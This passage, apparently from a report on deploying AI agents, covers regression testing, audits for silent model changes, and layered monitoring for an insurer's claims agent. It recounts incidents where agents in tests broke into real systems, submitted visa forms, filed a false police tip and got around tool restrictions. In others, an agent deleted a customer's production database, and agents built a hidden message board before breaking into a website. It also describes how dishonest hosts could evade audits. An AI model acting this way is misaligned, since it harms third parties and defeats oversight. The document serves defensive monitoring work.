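Suppose the agent handles 95% of test claims correctly, and the insurer wants to know whether a new version has fallen to 92%. A trial here means one run of one claim. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a fall that is real. For each version the insurer then needs

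n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,055 trials.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the middle bracket, each version's success rate times its failure rate measures how much its results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the difference between the two success rates, so smaller falls take many more trials to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,100 trials per version.

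If processing a claim costs 10 cents in computing, 2,110 trials cost $211. Most companies can afford that, but many teams try a few dozen examples and conclude that the new version is fine. With 100 trials per version, the insurer would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting the fall to 92%.

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem. A daily test at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year if the system never changed. A simple remedy is to repeat any failed test with fresh runs before acting on the result. Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system instead adds up evidence across successive checks and reports a change only when the total crosses a threshold.

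Failures that should almost never happen, such as sending a medical report to a stranger, need a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300, and the insurer would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1 in 10,000.

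At 10 cents each, 30,000 trials cost $3,000. They are practical only if code can check the addresses, because 30,000 emails are too many to read by hand. Even if the agent passed the test, the insurer would still need the mail filter, since an agent that handles 2,000 claims a day and fails once in 10,000 would misdirect 73 reports a year.

### Why correlated tasks weaken these figures

Both calculations assume independent trials, meaning that the result of one gives no hint about the next. Test claims are rarely like that. Suppose the insurer reaches 1,055 trials by running 211 claims five times each. If runs of the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is

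1,055 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 352.

If each version gets its own set of claims, the chance of detecting the fall to 92% then drops from 80% to about 37%.

Giving both versions the same claims recovers some of this loss, because a hard claim tends to be hard for both. Suppose each version runs once per claim, and the new version fails on 5% of all claims after the old one succeeded on them, but succeeds on another 2% that the old one failed. The success rate still falls by three points, but about 600 claims are enough to detect the fall.

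Repetition can distort the rule of three much more. Suppose the insurer runs 300 claims 100 times each, for 30,000 trials, but the agent makes its mistake only when two claimants share a surname and a date of birth, and then makes it every time. If none of the 300 claims has that feature, repeating them adds nothing, so the insurer has effectively run 300 trials and can only put the failure rate below 1 in 100.

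Results from tests run close together can also be correlated, since every test from one afternoon may reach the same group of servers. Spreading the runs over several days and separate sessions reduces this correlation and costs nothing extra.

### Staged release and rollback

No test set covers every claim, so a careful insurer releases a new version gradually. It can begin with a shadow run, in which the new version processes live claims but the scaffolding holds back its emails and payments. It can then give the new version a random 5% of claims while the old version handles the rest. Comparing the two versions over the same days is fairer than comparing this month with last month, because a storm would affect the claims that both versions handle.

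If an insurer handles 2,000 claims a day, the new version would get 100 of them. The old version's much larger share gives a precise estimate of its success rate, so the insurer needs only about 660 claims from the new version to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. Collecting them takes about a week, and staff then need time to check the outcomes. An insurer that moves all claims to the new version after two days without obvious problems has seen it handle only 200, too few to reliably detect a fall of that size.

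Rollback means returning to the previous set-up. The insurer should save the model version, instructions, tool code and settings together, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Rollback is possible only while the developer keeps the old version running, which depends on the notice period in the contract. It cannot undo completed actions, such as sending an email, so it helps to agree in advance which results will trigger it. The insurer cannot roll back a serving fault, and may have to switch hosts or return to handling claims by hand.

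### Detecting silent changes from outside

Researchers have developed tests that look for any change in a model's replies, without using the customer's own tasks. The tests work through the public interface (API), so the host does not have to cooperate. They compare endpoints, each of which is a particular model served by a particular host.

In an early landmark study from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted over several months. They compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, and this kind of benchmarking takes thousands of queries. Researchers have since developed ways to look for unannounced changes at a much lower cost.

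Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. Their test checks whether replies differ more between the two sources than within each one. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass does not guarantee that a provider is serving the model it claims to. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest host could recognise test questions and answer them with the right model, or use a cheaper model for only some requests.

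Log-probability tracking uses more information from each reply than the text alone. Some hosts return the model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens, and a slight change to the weights can shift these probabilities even when the visible text stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The hosts they asked either did not reply or would not give details, so the causes remain unknown. The method often can't be used, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that resells many models, returned probabilities.

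The same group's 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first word are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model shifts which one it produces. To find these prompts, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had publicly announced one of them, a redirection of requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

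| Method | Size of one check | Detection and errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | About 250 replies from each source | Median 77.4% power against altered models, at the 5% level | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking, 2025 | 10 one-token replies from each source | 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT, 2026 | 15 short replies | 0.9 on the same kind of scale | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
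| Leshin and colleagues, 2026 | 800 short replies | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check | Not given |
| Multiple-choice fingerprints, 2026 | 250 short replies | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit |
| API-TAIL, 2026 | 200 replies | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings; wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time | Under 16 cents, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor |

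The multiple-choice fingerprints come from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour certain answers, much as people asked for a random number often say seven. The researchers asked each of five such questions 50 times and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official source. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one model for another among 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and the results clearly distinguished substitutions from cases where the claimed model was served.

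Partial substitution is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for the host's temperature and similar settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. With 200 requests, Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to the same conditions, had no power to detect a host that swapped 10% of replies. API-TAIL also failed when replies to ordinary user requests came from an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform, detecting 10% substitution in none of the simulated audits, even with 400 requests. It also requires a local copy of the weights, so it can't be used to test Claude or GPT.

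The multiple-choice questions look like the most practical option for an insurer using a closed frontier model. Miao and colleagues designed them to compare a reseller with the official source, but the insurer could store the model's answers today and compare them with next month's. B3IT might also work, but only if the host shows the start of the model's output, and some hosts hide the reasoning that comes first.

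A positive result would not show that anything had gone wrong with the claims. A changed setting can trigger Miao and colleagues' test even when the model is the same. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an 80-reply audit flagged a different model 78% of the time, a change in how much the same model reasoned 61% of the time, and a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time. Small changes can also take hours to detect. Leshin and colleagues' system needed 18 hourly checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

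These audits therefore work best as a cheap first check. The insurer can run one every day for a few dollars a year, and run the full regression set when an audit detects a change. It should still run the scheduled regression tests, because short questions about colours may not reveal a fault that appears only in long claims.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in the servers and software that run Claude degraded its answers. Customers could not have detected these faults by checking only the model's name.

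Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first issue to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem far worse. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

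The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, occasionally made the shortcut discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

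| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Misrouting starts, at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | 0 |
| 25–26 August | The other two faults start | 20–21 |
| 29 August | Traffic change; complaints rise sharply | 24 |
| 31 August | Misrouting peaks at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 26 |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic makes its first fixes | 28–30 |
| 9 September | The status page describes two of the faults | 35 |
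| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the faulty code for Opus 3 | 38 |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its full account | 43 |

The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to fix it, and customers waited another five days for an explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025) for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. The last fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

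Several things slowed the company down. Its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Nobody immediately connected the surge on 29 August with that day's traffic change. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a harsher view from the software engineer Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code).

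A customer would have had even less chance of catching the misrouting early. Suppose the insurer's agent normally succeeded on 95% of claims, each claim took one request, and every misrouted request failed. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the success rate would have fallen to 94.2%, and the insurer would have needed about 13,800 trials from before the misrouting and as many from after it began to detect the drop. At the peak, when 16% were misrouted, the rate would have fallen to about 80%, and about 70 trials from each period would have been enough. An audit of 250 questions would have included about two misrouted requests in early August and 40 at the peak, and even the answers to those might have looked normal.

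Comparing hosts would have been more informative. At worst, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and neither platform had the other two faults. An insurer that ran its regression set directly through Anthropic and through Bedrock in the last days of August could have seen that results had got worse only on the direct route.

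### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers, but this time the models and servers were working normally. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort by default. Anthropic had chosen this deliberately to make it faster, and told users.
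- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final reply.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. The word limit had passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the damage it caused only by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

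The changes also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. An integrator that had built its claims product on the toolkit could have passed the faults on to the insurer, and an audit of the underlying model would not have found them. The insurer therefore has to run its regression set through the whole product, as its staff use it. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model. It will also add waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable, and release those changes gradually.

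## Monitoring a model connected to live tools and company data

A regression test set shows how the insurer's agent handles previously collected claims, usually with a copy of the database and an email tool that doesn't send anything. In live use, the agent works on current customer records and emails real people. A good test result is still useful, but it can be a poor guide to live use for several reasons.

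### Why test results may not carry over

One reason to monitor a model connected to live tools is that the tools have real permissions, and people are sometimes wrong about what those permissions allow. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In its first search of old transcripts, from roughly 141,000 runs, Anthropic found three real break-ins, all from these exercises and involving six runs. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

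Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The rate in Anthropic's review was 0.004%, though Anthropic counted only break-ins. A gap of that size still suggests that failure rates depend heavily on the set-up, so the insurer shouldn't assume that a rate from someone else's test applies to its own agent.

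Unfamiliar live data can also mislead a model. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target company shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. This resembles the insurer's mix-up between two claimants called Martin, but in all four runs Claude eventually recognised that the system was real and did not stop.

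Claude Mythos 5 made a different mistake when it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. It had already noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. The harmful code it published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An insurer's agent could similarly misread ordinary facts, for example by treating a type of policy introduced after its training as a mistake in the claim.

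Live tools are also often less reliable than simulated ones. In the third of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it looked for alternatives online and scanned about 9,000 of them. It broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Such persistence is useful when an agent needs another way to find a policy number, but dangerous when it takes the agent outside its task. The insurer can test for it by making the customer search time out on some test claims and seeing whether the agent stops, asks for help or tries something else.

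Documents from strangers may contain hostile instructions, and a test set contains only the ones its makers thought of. In a month-long public contest with more than $170,000 in prizes, participants sent over 1.8 million hostile prompts to agents running on 22 frontier models. The agents worked in closed test environments with simulated tools, memory and policies. They often broke explicit policies and took high-risk actions, and attacks that worked on one model tended to work on others. The insurer's normal mail is less hostile than the contest prompts, but a fraudster needs only one working prompt and may be able to copy it from someone else.

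Errors also accumulate over long runs. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 10 steps finishes without error 99% of the time, but a run of 200 steps only 82%. Agents can recover from some mistakes, which improves these figures, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely because the model continues from whatever is already in its input. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives some evidence of this. The model's total failure rate was 0.8% in one test. In another test, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, the rate of destructive behaviour in coding tasks was between 18% and 25%. The two tests probably differed in other ways, so the prewritten beginning may explain only part of the gap.

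Finally, a model may respond to signs that it is in a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when people were evaluating it. In Anthropic's exercises, the models did harmful things partly because they believed nothing was real, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better in tests than in live use. To check how much that belief mattered, Anthropic later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Telling the insurer's agent that its emails reach real people is therefore sensible, but it would be a weak safeguard on its own.

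Much of this evidence comes from models that were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers the same misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says those safeguards would have blocked it. It also warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison between models. Incidents that began with an ordinary task are more informative for an insurer.

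### Visa applications from a test

The visa applications that led to the White House's October demand came from an Anthropic test that involved no customer. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that testers asked a model, not one of Anthropic's most capable, to complete a practice version of a government form. After the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted incomplete applications.

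Reviewing old transcripts does not stop an agent that is still running. Anthropic's own reviewers found the 20 visa applications by reading transcripts. The first dates from May, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The other 19 came in August, after Anthropic had begun its internal audit in July. The company told US officials in early October, four to five months after the first application.

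Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes this among several cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or got around restrictions. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It notified each government agency involved.

In the same round of testing, on 18 July, an agent submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), citing Bloomberg, names the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and says it was working through tasks on arbitrary websites. Its testers had forbidden it to create accounts or buy anything. Sending a false witness statement involves neither, which shows that a list of forbidden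 actions can miss harmful ones. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip only in late September, about ten weeks later, and the police department called the delay in notifying it "unacceptable".

### A customer's production database

The database deletion of April 2026 happened in a real customer deployment. PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. In this report's terms, PocketOS was the deployer and Cursor's maker was the integrator.

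The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes. On 24 April it sent Railway a single request that deleted the production database, which customers depended on, and the backups stored with it. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that this took about nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS and Railway say the data has been restored.

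PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, publicly described the loss by the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, so slow detection was not the problem. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway's interface accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had access to a token, a kind of password for software, with permissions broad enough to reach from staging into production.

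This account comes from the customer that suffered the loss, which had reason to blame its suppliers. The general lesson holds whoever was most at fault, because any one of several ordinary precautions would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Crane also wrote that the agent had confessed in writing, but that is weak evidence about the cause. A model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the record in front of it, and engineers can read that record themselves.

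### Agents on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was affected by agents it had neither developed nor deployed. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the group's live website and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether models behave as intended, that involved another organisation, Trajectory Labs. They did not access any private data.

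An outsider in Epoch's position sees requests arriving at its website but cannot see what the agent's operator asked for. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which used web archives to study agents' requests. They found that on 17 June agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site, apparently to look up school statistics. The requests matched a question in a public benchmark, which suggests that someone was grading the agents on finding obscure facts. The activity included a crude, failed hacking attempt, and without the agents' reasoning, the researchers could not explain some of the requests just before it.

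An insurer may be affected by such an incident or cause one. Other companies' agents may visit its website and pose as employees, so its staff should not treat a message as genuine just because it uses a colleague's name. The insurer's own agent may disturb someone else's system, whose owner will then need a way to reach a person at the insurer.

The time it took for anyone to notice varied enormously across this year's incidents:

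| Event | Setting | Who noticed | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database deletion | Customer deployment | The customer | Within a day |
| Unsanctioned actions by AISI's agents | Test | AISI's security staff, who saw unusual data transfers | Contained about an hour after discovery |
| False police tip | Test | Anthropic, rechecking test results | About ten weeks |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's exercises | Test | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Up to three months for the first three found |
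| Requests to the Education Department | Apparently a test | Outside researchers | They told the department 100 days later |
| Visa applications | Test | Anthropic, reading transcripts | US officials heard four to five months after the first |

People noticed events quickly when something stopped working or when staff were already watching the relevant signal. The events they were slower to notice broke nothing that anyone depended on. A misdirected medical report would be similar, because the insurer's systems would keep working and only the recipient would know about the mistake.

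### Five layers of monitoring

The insurer can arrange its safeguards in the order in which they act, beginning with those that work before the agent does anything.

Limiting permissions comes first because it works even if nobody recognises the danger. The claims agent's account should let it open only the claims assigned to it, send email only to the address on the claim, and delete nothing. If PocketOS's agent had held a token that worked only in staging, the model's bad decision could not have affected the production data. The database or mail server has to enforce the limit, since a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Limits in the agent's own tools can also fail. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude got around restrictions in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Permissions do not prevent harm from actions they allow, such as sending the right claimant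 a letter that gives the wrong reason for refusing a claim.

The agent should need a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments, permanent deletions and sensitive messages to people outside the company. The person has to see the actual effect, such as "delete the production database and all its backups", because a request to "delete volume" followed by a long code is easy to approve by mistake. Approval becomes impractical at high volumes. If the agent sends 2,000 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, staff would spend about 17 hours a day on approvals and would probably stop reading carefully after the first few hundred harmless emails. The insurer could require approval only for emails with medical attachments.

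Making an action reversible is often cheaper. A mail server can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. Companies should keep backups where the agent's credentials do not work.

The next layer is to check the records of the system that received the request. The mail server logs where an email went, and the payment system logs how much money left the account. The agent's own summary can't replace these records. Case studies from Anthropic's alignment researchers include agents that altered records or hid a code change, and even an honest agent can be wrong about what its tools did. The insurer can automate this check, for example by confirming that each email's recipient and attachments belong to the same claim. This catches errors whatever their cause, unless the reference data is wrong. If the claim contains the wrong address,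 an email sent there will still match. The check also doesn't work on outside systems whose records the insurer cannot read, such as a government website.

Unusual tool calls are worth flagging even when they are within the agent's permissions. Simple rules can flag a website the agent has never visited, a search that returns thousands of customers, or a sudden rise in volume. A counter would have flagged 200,000 requests to one site in a day. But volume is a crude signal. Only 13 of the 899 archived requests to Canada's national archives that Cable and colleagues also examined contained attempted attacks, so finding those would have required reading each request. A second model can do that by reading the trace, but text that misleads the agent might mislead the second model too. Neither method is likely to catch the Martin email, because it looks like every other email the agent sends.

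In the last layer, people read a random sample of complete runs. Only this layer can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a gradual change in how the agent treats doubtful claims. It is too slow to prevent anything and usually misses rare events. Reading runs also shows whether the logs are good enough, since a reviewer who can't follow a normal run won't be able to follow an incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals from their logs.

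Applied to the two best-documented cases and to the insurer's own example, the layers would probably have worked as follows:

| Layer | Visa applications | Database deletion | Martin's medical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Prevented, if the agent could open only the practice page | Prevented, if the token worked only in staging | Prevented, if the mail tool required the address and attachment to match the claim |
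| Human approval | Prevented, if the person noticed that the site was real | Probably prevented | Uncertain, because both surnames look right |
| Check in the receiving system | Not possible for an outsider | Too late, but shows what is missing | Prevented, if the filter runs before delivery |
| Flagging unusual calls | Likely to flag a new website | Useful only if it also blocks the call | Unlikely to help |
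| Sampled review | Found later, as Anthropic's transcript reviews did | Too late | Found only if the sample includes that run |

Limited permissions look best in all three columns, partly because the right limit is easy to name after an incident. The insurer has to choose its limits beforehand, and each one may also stop the agent from doing something useful. The insurer will therefore need the later layers for harm it did not foresee when it set the limits.

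### How many alerts people can check

A monitor that flags unusual tool calls can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 1 million tool calls a month, of which 20 are harmful. (The insurer's agent, with 2,000 claims a day and about ten tool calls per claim, would make roughly 600,000 a month.) The monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and 0.1% of harmless ones.

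- True alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Time to check them at ten minutes each: 1,018 × 10 minutes ≈ 170 hours

That is slightly more than one person's full working month. Only about one alert in 57 is real, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by about 50,000 to one, and even a tiny error rate among them produces far more alerts than all the harmful calls together. The monitor also misses two harmful calls and flags the other 18. Someone who has dismissed 56 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it properly, in which case the company would act on fewer than 18 harmful calls.

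Changing the set-up makes a large difference:

| Set-up | True alerts | False alarms | Harmful calls missed | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 18 | 1,000 | 2 | 170 |
| More sensitive: 99% detection, 0.5% false alarm rate | 19.8 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 837 |
| More selective: 90% detection, 0.01% false alarm rate | 18 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Original monitor, but only on the tenth of calls that send, pay or change something | 18 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
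| Original monitor, with a one-minute first look that clears 90% of false alarms | 18 | 1,000 | 2 | 37 |

The more sensitive monitor catches about two more harmful calls a month but takes 667 more hours of staff time. The extra time might be reasonable if each harmful call could kill someone. When the harm is a misdirected letter, the insurer would do better to spend the time tightening permissions.

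Monitoring only the calls that change something is the easiest improvement, because the company already knows which tools send emails or make payments. The row assumes that all 20 harmful calls are of this kind. That would be false if the agent read medical records it had no reason to open, so the insurer would still want a simple rule for bulk searches. The one-minute first look saves time only if people do it well, because a hurried person who clears 90% of the false alarms may also clear some of the real ones.

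Grouping alerts by run can save more time. One confused run may produce 30 alerts, which a person can judge together in a few minutes. Grouping also means that if the 20 harmful calls all belong to one run, the company needs to catch only one to find the rest. But the monitor may miss all 20 for the same reason, so a 90% detection rate does not guarantee that it will find 18 in any particular month.

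The number of harmful calls is the least certain figure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists some rates from Anthropic's own monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. In a million responses, that would be fewer than 100 cases of getting around restrictions and fewer than two unauthorised transfers, so 20 harmful calls is plausible. However, these rates include only what Anthropic's monitors found, and they are measured per response rather than per tool call.

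A company can estimate its monitor's detection rate by planting harmful tool calls in copies of old traces and counting how many the monitor flags. It can't learn this rate from its alerts, because missed calls don produce any. If the monitor flags 90 out of 100 planted calls, the true rate for that kind of call is probably between about 82% and 95%. The result applies only to the kinds of harm the company thought to plant.

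Random review is a poor way to find such rare events. At ten tool calls per run, a million calls are 100,000 runs. Reading 1% of them at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, nearly as long as checking all the alerts. If the 20 harmful calls are in 20 different runs, the reviewers will find one about every five months. The insurer might therefore read 50 or 100 runs a month to look for problems it had not foreseen, and use the monitor for known dangers.

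All these figures are based on the assumption that an alert is still useful when somebody reads it. At PocketOS, even a perfect alert would have left only nine seconds to respond. Anthropic has dealt with this in its own tests by adding a real-time classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories. According to Anthropic, when the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

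With automatic blocking, each false alarm interrupts a task. At 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs, the monitor would stop up to 1% of claims, and staff would have to finish them by hand. An insurer could probably accept these interruptions for payments and deletions. For a call that only reads a record, the insurer could check the alert later the same day and let the agent continue in the meantime.

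Someone must also be able to respond to a real alert outside office hours by suspending the agent's account and cancelling its credentials. Some of the damage may be on other companies' systems. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to remove what the agents had left there, suspend the account and notify the affected users. The insurer should decide in advance who may switch the agent off and how staff will process claims while it is off.

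## Deciding whether an event must be reported, and reporting it

When a company learns of a problem through an alert or a phone call, it seldom knows yet whether the law requires a report. It has to work that out while it is still limiting the damage, and some deadlines expire long before anyone can explain what the model did.

### From first alert to closed case

1. Contain the damage by withdrawing the permission that is doing harm, such as the agent's right to send email. Switching everything off stops useful work and may lose data that the software held only in memory.
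2. Preserve the evidence before repairing anything. Save the instructions, tool code, settings and model version, stop the automatic deletion of traces, and ask the integrator and the developer in writing to keep their records.
3. Establish the harm from the logs of the systems that carried out the agent's requests. Find out whom it affected, what they lost and whether it is continuing.
4. Identify the likely cause well enough to prevent a repeat and to tell suppliers what to look for. A complete explanation can wait.
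5. Compare the facts with each law separately. Write down every answer, including each "no", with the time and the reasons.
6. Notify the authorities, the people harmed and the suppliers.
7. Update the notices and correct any mistakes in them. Close the case once every open question has an answer, or a record of why nobody can answer it.

These steps overlap, but repairing a system before saving the evidence can be harmful. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal software server. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped a message board the agents had improvised there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another team had seen agents using the board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and within days they broke into Hugging Face.

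Investigators also need tools that will process the evidence. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried hosted frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. An insurer studying hidden instructions in a claim form could be blocked by the same filters, so it should choose and test a fallback model in advance.

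### When each clock starts

| Rule | What starts the clock | What the company may not know yet |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasonable certainty that a security failure has exposed, lost or altered personal data | The cause and the exact number of people |
| DORA | Classifying the incident as major, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | The cause and the final cost |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Identifying a serious incident | Which part of the system failed |
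| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Finding that the system at least probably caused the incident, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | The root cause |
| California SB 53 | The developer's discovery of a critical safety incident | Why the model behaved as it did |
| US securities rules | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Its full effect on the business |

For most deployers, the most important deadline is the GDPR's, which is 72 hours from when the company becomes aware of a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines allow a short investigation before a company counts as aware. An automatic alert may therefore not start the 72 hours, but a phone call in which a claimant reads out a stranger's diagnosis almost certainly does. Nights and weekends count towards the 72 hours. If the starting time is doubtful, counting from the first alert is safest.

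Companies have more discretion under the securities rules because they decide what is material, though they may not delay the decision unreasonably. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies told investors about fewer than 2% of matched AI incidents, which may partly reflect this discretion. The finding is weak evidence of concealment, since many of those incidents were probably too small to matter to an investor.

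### Filing while the cause is unknown

None of these rules requires a finished investigation before the first notice. A GDPR notice has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the company's response, but not the root cause. California requires even less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three required items: the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

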